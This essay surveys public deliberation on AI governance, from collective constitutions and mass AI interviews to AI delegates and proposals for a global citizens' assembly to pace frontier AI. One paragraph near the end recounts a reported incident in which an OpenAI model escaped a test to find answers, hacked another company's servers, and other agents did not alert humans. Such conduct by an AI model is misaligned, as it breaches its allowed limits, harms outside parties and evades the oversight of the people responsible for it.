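Landemore tells Anthropic's chief executive that the company's researchers have already shown that the first tier can work and scale. She means a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The rules formed a "constitution", a list of principles used to train the model. An AI system compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns from these choices.

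*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of group A that agreed with it by the share of group B that did:

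score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution, a rule that stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.765 and pass. If 99% and 60% agreed, it would score 0.594 and fail, even though about 80% of all participants would support it if the groups were equal in size.

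The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas (95) as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried them found little difference in helpfulness. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

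Public input did no obvious harm to the model and improved it on one measure, bias. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls that difference clear but small. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its principles.

The claim that the method can scale has much less support. The experiment covered one country, and the organisers screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. In a global consultation, the software would probably find more than two opinion groups, which would make high scores harder to reach. With ten groups, a statement that 90% of every group supported would score only 0.35. To reach 0.723, it would need about 97% support in each. Organisers could accept lower scores, but they would then be deciding how much dissent to ignore.

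The rule also removes the most contested questions. It excluded one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed on both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve any conflict between the remaining principles. A global draft made this way would record what people already agree on and leave nearly all disagreements to the slower tiers.

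### Nearly 81,000 interviews in a week

Landemore's other main example involved far more people. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever, a claim that The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls plausible.

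The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions but adapted its follow-ups to the answers, which gave it an advantage over a questionnaire. Many people began by saying they wanted to get more work done, but when the interviewer asked what that would let them do, they talked about spending time with their families. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better and more meaningful work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

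Collecting the answers took a week, and Anthropic published its analysis about three months later, in March 2026. If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every 129 days, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months. So a draft "within months" is a realistic goal.

But the interviews didn't produce anything like a draft. Participants described their own hopes and fears without hearing anyone else's or approving a common text. Anthropic says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but that does not commit the company to any particular change. The study is good evidence that an AI system can question a great many people quickly, but not that their answers can be turned into principles they would accept.

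### The Habermas Machine and newer trials

In 2024, Google DeepMind published a system designed for that missing step. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach mutual understanding by giving one another reasons. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as a ranked-choice election combines votes. Members rank the winning statements and write criticisms, and the system produces a revised set. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

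Participants endorsed these statements more strongly than ones written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar results with a representative sample of the British public. But participants responded only to drafts and never talked to one another. They also worked in small groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about writing a text for billions of people.

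Researchers have since tried AI at other stages of deliberation. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews several trials from 2025. In one, an AI system that added no information asked people to spell out the arguments for their own view, and their positions became less extreme. In another, charts of what people actually thought increased agreement across party lines. A tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation on a discussion platform. Enríquez and colleagues favour using AI this way, but conclude only that such tools can work in carefully designed settings. Such tools are rarer in government, though Taiwan has reportedly used AI summaries.

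### Delegates that speak for people

People still judge the Habermas Machine's output. Some researchers want to go further and use AI delegates, which learn the views of a person or population and take part in decisions on their behalf. A delegate could respond to a new AI model within minutes, without anyone convening a panel.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes delegates for regulation. In its example, a company's AI system obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond by democratic means. An AI regulator could act in time by predicting what the population would approve. But according to the paper, if the regulator predicts from past preferences, nobody can hold it to account, and its predictions depend on people not changing their minds when circumstances change.

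Their remedy is to give delegates people's reasons as well as their preferences. In an earlier study they cite, an AI interviewer asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. When people began with a slogan, the interviewer asked what they would consider when choosing the words, and some mentioned giving the girl a chance to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of the values expressed in these answers to another in that situation. The judgments form a network called a "moral graph", which software can use to identify the values participants considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair.

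That is impressive on a divisive subject, but it is far from a regulator. Edelman and colleagues ask whether their method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. Another test would be to have delegates predict the public's verdict on a new case, and then ask the public.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested delegates for individuals. In their experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities on topics in AI safety, such as privacy. Each person tried three methods in random order:

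- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- With a delegate, an AI agent interviewed the person and then debated in their place.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed the person and wrote the budget without a debate.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Delegates closed about half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on these ratings, and 68% of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Participants considered using a delegate nearly as fair as speaking for themselves.

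But participants did not debate with another person, even in direct discussion. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare delegates with a discussion among people, opinions split evenly. The experiment shows that many people would accept a delegate for a task like this one, but it does not show that delegates would reach the same conclusions as a citizens' assembly.

The researchers also ran thousands of debates in which AI systems played the people as well as the delegates. A delegate had more influence if it spoke later, or if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. People who knew these tricks could gain an unfair advantage. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

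Before using budgets, Anthis and colleagues had delegates write policy statements in ordinary language. In all 1,000 debates, the delegates agreed by the earliest point they could stop, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forced delegates to disagree. The Belgian panel's broadest messages had the same weakness, since almost anyone could accept them. A global constitution might win approval just as easily and settle just as little, unless the consultation also asked people to choose between aims.

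### Who would be left out

The users of AI systems are not a fair sample of humanity, and Landemore concedes that this would limit the draft's legitimacy. In Anthropic's interviews, for example, about 29% of interviewees lived in North America, which has about 5% of the world's people, while only 6% came from South Asia, which has about a quarter.

Statisticians can give more weight to underrepresented regions, but they cannot recover the views of people who do not use AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. The heaviest users were also much less inclined to slow or stop AI development. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, almost the same as the 71% of the whole population. A consultation of AI users could therefore fairly reflect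 whether the public wants regulation but misrepresent how much risk it accepts.

Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States ratified its constitution in 1788 and did not secure women's right to vote nationwide until 1920.

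A simpler remedy is to survey a random sample of a few thousand people from many countries, including people who have never used a chatbot. This sample would represent the world better than hundreds of millions of volunteers. It would take longer to recruit, and some countries would obstruct it, but organisers could run it alongside the open consultation and compare the results.

### Models' values and unreliable summaries

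An AI interviewer chooses the follow-up questions, and an AI system groups the answers, so a model's leanings can affect the draft at both stages. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes them poor at testing an opinion.

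Enríquez and colleagues report that AI summaries underrepresent minority opinions and change with the order in which a model receives the contributions. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave majority and minority opinions their proper weight at first, but gave minority opinions too much weight after members had written criticisms. Because summaries can err in either direction, organisers cannot rely on one standard correction and would have to test each system on views they already knew.

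Landemore suggests having several models argue over the draft, because their disagreements would leave a record that people could inspect. She also mentions tools that examine a model's inner workings. But models trained on similar material may share blind spots, and a debate among them can favor some models over others. Anthis and colleagues found that delegates running on one of Anthropic's Claude models had more influence than delegates running on four other companies' models.

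The 2023 experiment offers a better safeguard. Anyone with the votes can recalculate which statements passed, and Huang and colleagues published the anonymised data and their code. A global consultation could use language models to translate and group people's answers, then let people vote on the resulting statements and count the votes with a published formula. Participants would then have approved the exact wording and not have to trust a summary of what they meant.

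### Companies that write the questions

Landemore wants the heads of AI companies to start the process because they can reach people no government can. These executives also have a lot to lose from some possible answers. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

Even a well-meaning organiser makes many choices that affect the result. In 2023, for example, the moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was sensible for a training experiment, but in a consultation on what AI should be allowed to do, the same decision would have removed a serious proposal because it did not suit the company's method. The European panel on virtual worlds had a similar problem when the Commission asked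 only how the technology should develop.

Landemore proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly, to keep the companies that started the process from controlling it. But by then the companies would already have chosen the questions and produced the draft. It would be safer for an independent body to write the questions and hold the answers from the beginning, while the companies supplied only access to their users. This might add some weeks, but it would prevent the companies from deciding what the public could discuss.

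### Whether changing one's mind takes time

Enríquez and colleagues make the most basic objection to a fast process, which is that people need time to understand other views, revise their own and find terms they can accept. They argue that this work "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. They think AI should make information easier to get but leave the thinking to people.

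The three-speed proposal cites research on deliberative forums that usually last a few days, so its argument does not show that an assembly needs 47 weeks. Opinions can also change within hours, as they did in Taiwan on disclosing algorithms. In the experiment with delegates, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they debated in person and by 13.9 points when a delegate debated for them. Some of that change may be noise, because people rarely give identical answers twice and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without a debate. Changes of opinion are also easier to measure than improvements in judgment.

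Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), who mostly work in organisations that promote or support deliberation, object for a different reason in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. They argue that an assembly also gives its members practice in listening, reasoning and handling conflict. A delegate may predict a person's conclusion, but the person gains none of that practice. Practitioners say that when an AI system summarises a discussion and hands it back as "what you said", it puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

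Chwalisz and colleagues accept some uses of AI. They think transcription and translation have almost none of this drawback, and they accept an AI-written first summary if the group can revise it. They admit that researchers have not yet tested how many of these tools affect people's abilities, so much of their case rests on reasoning. Their objection also matters less for a global text than for a local assembly, since even a very large assembly would train only a tiny share of humanity.

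These objections are serious for the AI consultation, where people answer alone, but much weaker for the live online deliberation in Landemore's second tier. Organisers may not need to delay that tier. As she points out, Meta and Stanford held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. Taiwan's ministry presented its results to companies within four weeks. An AI consultation is probably the fastest way to question hundreds of millions of people, but not the only way to get a draft within months. Organisers could begin with live discussions among several thousand randomly chosen people and use the AI interviews to suggest topics.

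### Whether the first draft would be revised

The plan depends on the slower tiers taking over before the first draft "hardens into something unexamined", but Landemore does not say who would ensure that they do. Once a draft existed, companies could train models on it and governments could cite it. People who liked the text would have a reason to delay the assemblies, and the consultation's funders might feel they had done enough.

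Landemore models the text on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 and has never amended. Governments added to it through two binding treaties, which they completed in 1966. The first version of her text could also go unrevised. If a declaration gains its influence over decades, as she says, there is also less reason to rush that version.

The companies' record suggests a different danger, that nobody would use the draft. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways to gather public input on AI. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Anthropic's experiment showed that a public constitution was workable, but the company wrote its next one without a similar public process. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document as the company's own vision for Claude.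 *Claude's Constitution* itself credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. Landemore says the outsiders were a handful of experts.

The same history shows that a company can easily replace such a document. Anthropic went from a list of 58 principles in 2023 to a long explanatory text in January 2026. A model's constitution can change with the next round of training, whereas changing an international declaration requires many governments to agree. A quick draft is therefore safer as guidance for companies' models than as a declaration signed by states.

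Organisers could also make revision the default by giving the first draft an end date, as Cambridge did with its moratorium. The draft could expire after about eighteen months unless a randomly chosen body had confirmed or replaced it. Funders could set aside money for that body before the AI interviews began, and the draft could list the questions people disagreed on so its members knew where to start. If the body never met, companies could no longer cite the draft as the public's view.

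## The 2026 proposal for a global assembly to set the pace of frontier AI

Landemore's August plan would speed up deliberation. A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed instead that a global citizens' assembly should decide how fast frontier AI advances. Deliberation looks slow compared with AI development, and the assembly would control the pace of that development. But somebody would have to organise the assembly while companies were still racing to advance AI.

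### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes, however, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not help work out the details.

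Landemore and Tang argue that the executives cannot end the race just by agreeing with one another. Each company fears that if it slows down, a rival will pull ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same about each other. The two races are linked because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.

To show that cooperation is possible, Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a certain but much smaller meal, but then those who stayed go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will.

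In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gains by continuing to race. The table gives illustrative scores for one of two laboratories.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

If the laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. With four rivals, any of whom could spoil the slowdown, the laboratory would need to be about 90% sure that each one will slow down, assuming they decide independently. This is why Landemore and Tang think the players need assurance more than punishment.

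The result changes if a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. With a 5 in place of the 3 in the table, racing is better whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance is useless here, because a laboratory would race even if it were certain its rival would wait. President Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Anyone who believes that literally is in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, so their argument works only for governments that take this danger seriously.

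### What a trusted witness would add

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification by reporting whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they applied, so a rival company would have little reason to rely on their reports, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang want an assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

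Members chosen by lottery would have no stake in which company won, but they could not inspect data centres themselves, so technical inspectors would still have to find out what each company was training. The assembly could choose those inspectors, set the thresholds they applied and question them in public. That would make the inspectors more credible, provided governments gave them access.

Rivals have sometimes checked each other's compliance without a neutral party. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, so each side could rely on its own people. The United States and China could in principle inspect each other's data centres. The case for an assembly is stronger where the two governments might agree on a pace that suited them but endangered everyone else.

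### Who would sit and what they would decide

The assembly is meant to represent humanity's diversity. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Few American politicians would accept such a group deciding what American companies may build. Organisers could reserve more seats for the countries that develop frontier AI, but seats would then reflect national power as well as population. China's government could also influence who entered the lottery or what its citizens felt free to say.

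The assembly would set the pace of frontier AI without necessarily stopping all development. Tang explained this in an interview with Japanese television, comparing AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Tang said that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep accelerating, while developers should move computing power away from systems that nobody understands. Members would therefore have to decide which kinds of AI to slow, for how long, and what evidence should end the slowdown.

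How soon a global assembly could meet depends on what already exists. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore's August 2026 plan allowed several years for the process leading to one. If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubled every 129 days, it would grow about 360-fold in three years, so an assembly that met at the end of such a process could hardly set the pace of the systems people worry about now.

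An existing organisation would be quicker than a new one. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was launched in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Both writers are involved in running or establishing it. Its first subject was climate, and they planned for it to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. None of the three governments they name controls a leading AI company.

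### Other proposals to slow or limit frontier AI

The executives' statements in September followed a letter from their own staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed in late July 2026. By late September, it had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Tang quotes it in SayIt's *2026 07 31 civic wave* (2026).

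Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

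| Proposal | Who would decide | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government and others that join the effort | Through their governments |
| Evaluators inside companies, September | Each company | None in a voluntary promise |
| Amodei's plan, November | Legislators write the rules, and officials can block training | Through elected legislators |
| OpenAI's limits, November | The companies, by agreement | None in an agreement between companies |
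| Landemore and Tang's assembly, September | Members chosen to represent humanity | They set the pace |

OpenAI's limits also need a metric. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on perplexity could become outdated as quickly as the EU's computing threshold did.

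The companies' proposals leave open how much danger is acceptable, the question that defenders of assemblies most want the public to decide. Altman has called "some bad things happening" acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026) quotes this in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin wants any governing body to be at least representative, transparent and accountable.

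In five American polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix. Each poll used different wording, which probably explains part of the range. Respondents did not have to decide how long a delay should last or what they would give up for it. An assembly could ask its members those questions, and people in countries with fewer doctors and teachers might answer them differently from Americans.

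### Fitting an assembly into 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposed wait is a useful test because it gives deliberation a deadline. Citizens could use the 8.6 to 12.9 weeks to advise on whether a company should let its new model help build the next one.

The calculation below uses the OECD's durations, with 12 weeks as typical preparation time and five weeks as fast. For a panel recruited beforehand, it assumes two weeks' notice.

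| Format | Preparation | Meetings | Total | Time left in a 60-day wait | Time left in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average full assembly | 12 weeks | 47 weeks | 413 days | None | None |
| Average jury or panel | 12 weeks | 5 weeks | 119 days | None | None |
| Fast preparation, average meetings | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 70 days | None | 20 days |
| Fast preparation, four days of meetings in a week | 5 weeks | 1 week | 42 days | 18 days | 48 days |
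| Panel recruited beforehand, average meetings | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 49 days | 11 days | 41 days |
| Panel recruited beforehand, four days of meetings in a week | 2 weeks | 1 week | 21 days | 39 days | 69 days |

A typical one-off process would take too long. Even an average jury, with typical preparation, would finish a month after the longer wait had ended. An assembly with the shortest usual preparation and four days of meetings, the OECD's recommended minimum, would finish with two and a half to seven weeks left for officials.

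Recruiting the panel in advance cuts this from 42 days to 21. But members also need evidence about the new model, which may not be ready by the time they can meet. If evaluators need 30 days to test the model, a panel recruited in advance could start on day 30 and finish on day 37. A one-off assembly that began preparing on the first day could start on day 35 and finish on day 42, so advance recruitment would save only five days.

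It would still make the timetable much more reliable. Five weeks is close to the shortest preparation time in the OECD's data, which come mostly from processes within a single country. A global assembly would have to run lotteries in dozens of countries, obtain visas or set up internet connections, and find interpreters. It could meet a 60-day deadline only if organisers had done nearly all of this before the wait began.

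Members could also learn the basics in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people who would serve two years and choose among constitutions for AI models. They would spend three months learning about AI before their terms began, as long as Amodei's whole wait. Like any standing panel on AI, they would still need a new briefing on each model.

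One panel could not review every model. If four companies each triggered the wait twice a year, and the panel met for four days on each model, it would have to meet 32 days a year. Toronto's planning panel held about six regular meetings a year. Organisers could rotate several panels, or ask citizens to set conditions in advance and have specialists check each model against them.

### What to leave to specialists

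A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good as effectively as possible, develops the second option. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Citizens are well placed to decide what society values and how much risk it should bear. They can also set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, which requires speed, expert knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share.

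In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (July 2026) recounts an incident that shows how this would work. An OpenAI model broke out of a test to look for the answers and hacked another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents took part, and none tried to alert a human. A citizens' assembly could have done nothing useful that day, but it could have decided a year earlier that a company must stop any test that reaches an outsider's computers, tell the owner within 24 hours, and get independent approval before resuming. Engineers would then trace what had happened, and a citizens' panel could later review whether the company had followed the rules.

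The timing suits deliberation because citizens do the slow work before and after an emergency, when a few more weeks rarely matter. During the emergency, officials can respond within limits that the public has already accepted. However, those limits may not cover what happens. For example, a rule about outsiders' computers would not cover a model that copied itself within the company's own network. Officials would then have to act on the principle behind the rule, and the later review would matter more.

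A bigger difficulty is that technical advice can hide a choice about values. In Michigan, a commission chosen partly by lottery has final authority over electoral district maps. Its members are mostly political outsiders, and its first maps scored very well on fairness between the parties. But *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes how the commissioners deferred almost entirely to their voting rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45% in certain districts. The commissioners followed this advice despite their own doubts and strong objections from Detroit residents. A federal court then struck down several Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

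This criticism comes from a supporter. Bagenstos helped draft the constitutional amendment that created the commission and considers its first round of work a success overall. The commission hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights, and its general counsel considered it part of the job to enforce that lawyer's advice. The amendment restrained party insiders but put no similar check on experts.

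The same could happen with AI if an evaluator told citizens that a model's risk was "low". That word combines an estimate of what might happen with a judgement about how much danger is tolerable. Assembly members could ask evaluators for the estimate alone and hear from a second team with no ties to the first. In Cambridge, the review board heard from Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute without anyone having to arrange it.

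### Whether "who decides" is a lasting question

Defenders of assemblies often cite "who should decide about AI?" as a question that no new model can settle. As a moral question, it does stay relevant as models change. People who think a company should not decide alone how much danger the public must accept have the same reason to think so when its next model is ten times more capable.

But the range of possible answers may shrink. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that companies are already making constitutional choices "on schedules the public does not set and cannot see". The same company trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and rewrites the rules for using it. Customers cannot transfer to a competitor the history and corrections they have built up with one company's system. Every month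 of use makes it harder to leave, so the later a law gave users the right to move, the more it would have to undo.

The employees' letter is another example. It attracted attention because the companies depend on the people who signed it, who could refuse to work or leave. If AI systems take over most of the research, the companies will depend less on their staff, and this check on executives will weaken. An assembly might conclude in 2029 that employees should have a say over dangerous projects, but by then employees might have little power to insist on it.

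This would be the kind of missed decision that Collingridge's dilemma predicts. The assembly's reasons would still be valid, but someone else would have settled the matter in practice.

Late answers can still be useful. The US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, after the company had dominated the oil industry for decades. The telephone company AT&T agreed to its break-up in 1982. In both cases the government still had clear authority over the company. The public can therefore safely deliberate slowly about who decides, as long as public institutions keep enough power to carry out the answer. If that power is in doubt, they need a temporary rule to preserve it while people deliberate, as the 1976 moratorium did for Cambridge. The wait in Amodei's plan could serve this purpose if officials also had the power to extend it.

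### States that ignore the result

No government has to obey a global assembly. Landemore and Tang partly anticipate this by comparing the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters need confidence in one another rather than a ruler. But the assembly could not provide that confidence without inspections, and only governments can let inspectors in or make companies do so.

Tang points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Companies were slow to replace harmful refrigerants until the treaty set a date for ending their use, and investors then pressed managers to switch. The treaty also addressed the fear of acting alone, because it would take effect only when at least 11 countries, which together used two-thirds of the harmful chemicals, had ratified it. Governments could likewise promise to follow an assembly's pace once enough of their rivals had made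 the same promise, so that nobody would have to slow down first.

The comparison has limits, because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for the refrigerants, whereas a country that gives up a lead in AI may believe it is giving up military power.

Politics makes agreement harder still. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, describes how prominent Americans dismiss campaigns for a slowdown as manipulation that China backs or benefits from. Trump said only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centres. An assembly with 17 Chinese members would immediately face the same accusation. Organisers could publish their funding, the lottery and all the evidence members hear, but people who distrust the idea might not look at any of it.

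Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. Singer thinks a comprehensive treaty may be too ambitious, but that a deal limited to what both sides accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes. The two governments could instead start with narrow agreements. Citizens could then have a smaller and more realistic role, serving on an international panel that reviews at fixed intervals whether those agreements still protect the public.

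### Secret evidence

Members would need to know what a company's newest model can do before judging whether the company may proceed. But the company will want to protect its trade secrets, and some test results could help a criminal, for instance by showing how a model assists with a biological weapon. National governments can vet their own officials before showing them such material, but no process for vetting 100 people from dozens of countries would satisfy both the US and Chinese governments.

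Evaluators could review everything, judge it against limits that citizens had set beforehand, and give members only their conclusions. Similarly, in American trials that involve classified evidence, a judge may let the jury see an unclassified summary. But members would have to trust the people who write the summary, and readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic face the same problem.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle for the questions citizens are best suited to answer. Assembly members do not need to see a recipe for a pathogen to decide that no company should release a system that provides one. They would need much more detail to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to build its successor, which is a good reason to leave that decision to officials and specialists who apply limits set by the public.

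### The cost of waiting

Delaying better systems hurts people who would benefit from them, such as patients waiting for a new drug. Suppose a company normally produces a much stronger model every six months and uses each one to build the next. If no other work overlapped with the wait, adding 60 days would slow this cycle by about a quarter, and 90 days would slow it by a third. The slowdown would be smaller if engineers could use the wait to make other improvements.

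Companies still racing elsewhere would keep improving their systems. If the best systems' time horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows about 1.4-fold in 60 days and 1.6-fold in 90. A company several months ahead could wait that long and keep its lead, but one a few weeks ahead would lose it.

Citizens can deliberate during any wait that evaluators already need, so an assembly adds delay only if it takes longer than their work. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes deliberation in *AI Governance* as a way "to slow things down just enough" to reach decisions that are legitimate and take safety into account. How much is enough depends on what people learn from the extra weeks, which a law could require companies and evaluators to publish after each wait.

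It would also be risky for governments to postpone any limit until a global assembly had met, because AI companies could race for years with a good excuse. Landemore and Tang's proposal would be safer alongside a temporary rule like Amodei's than as a substitute for one.

### Where official efforts stand

The American government has rejected a slowdown. After Amodei published the November plan, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", or rules that established companies design for their own benefit (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The September promises therefore still depend on the companies that made them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls voluntary commitments a start but argues that safety will require enforceable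 standards and independent oversight.

The United Nations has made more progress on institutions than on rules. All 193 member states adopted the 2024 Global Digital Compact, which commits them to cooperate more closely on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries can look for common ground. Neither has power over companies. In September 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Altman was due to brief the Security Council on what AI means for international security.

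António Guterres, who made AI a priority as UN Secretary-General, leaves office at the end of 2026 after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of his successor is therefore critical for AI governance. Much of the UN's work on AI has depended on the Secretary-General's attention, and a new Secretary-General could give it lower priority.

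Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that includes the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, wants citizens to have a regular place in this system, with community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It launched a white paper in July 2026 and, later that month, published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. In September it held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

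The track is much less ambitious than Landemore and Tang's proposal. Citizens would inform discussions between governments, but governments would still make every decision. This limited role makes the track easier for states to accept, and existing groups could start local assemblies without waiting for a treaty. But governments could welcome the citizens' views and then ignore them, as officials did with the broader messages of the Belgian panel on AI. A deadline for governments to reply in writing, like the three months that ministers have in Brussels, would make those views harder to ignore.

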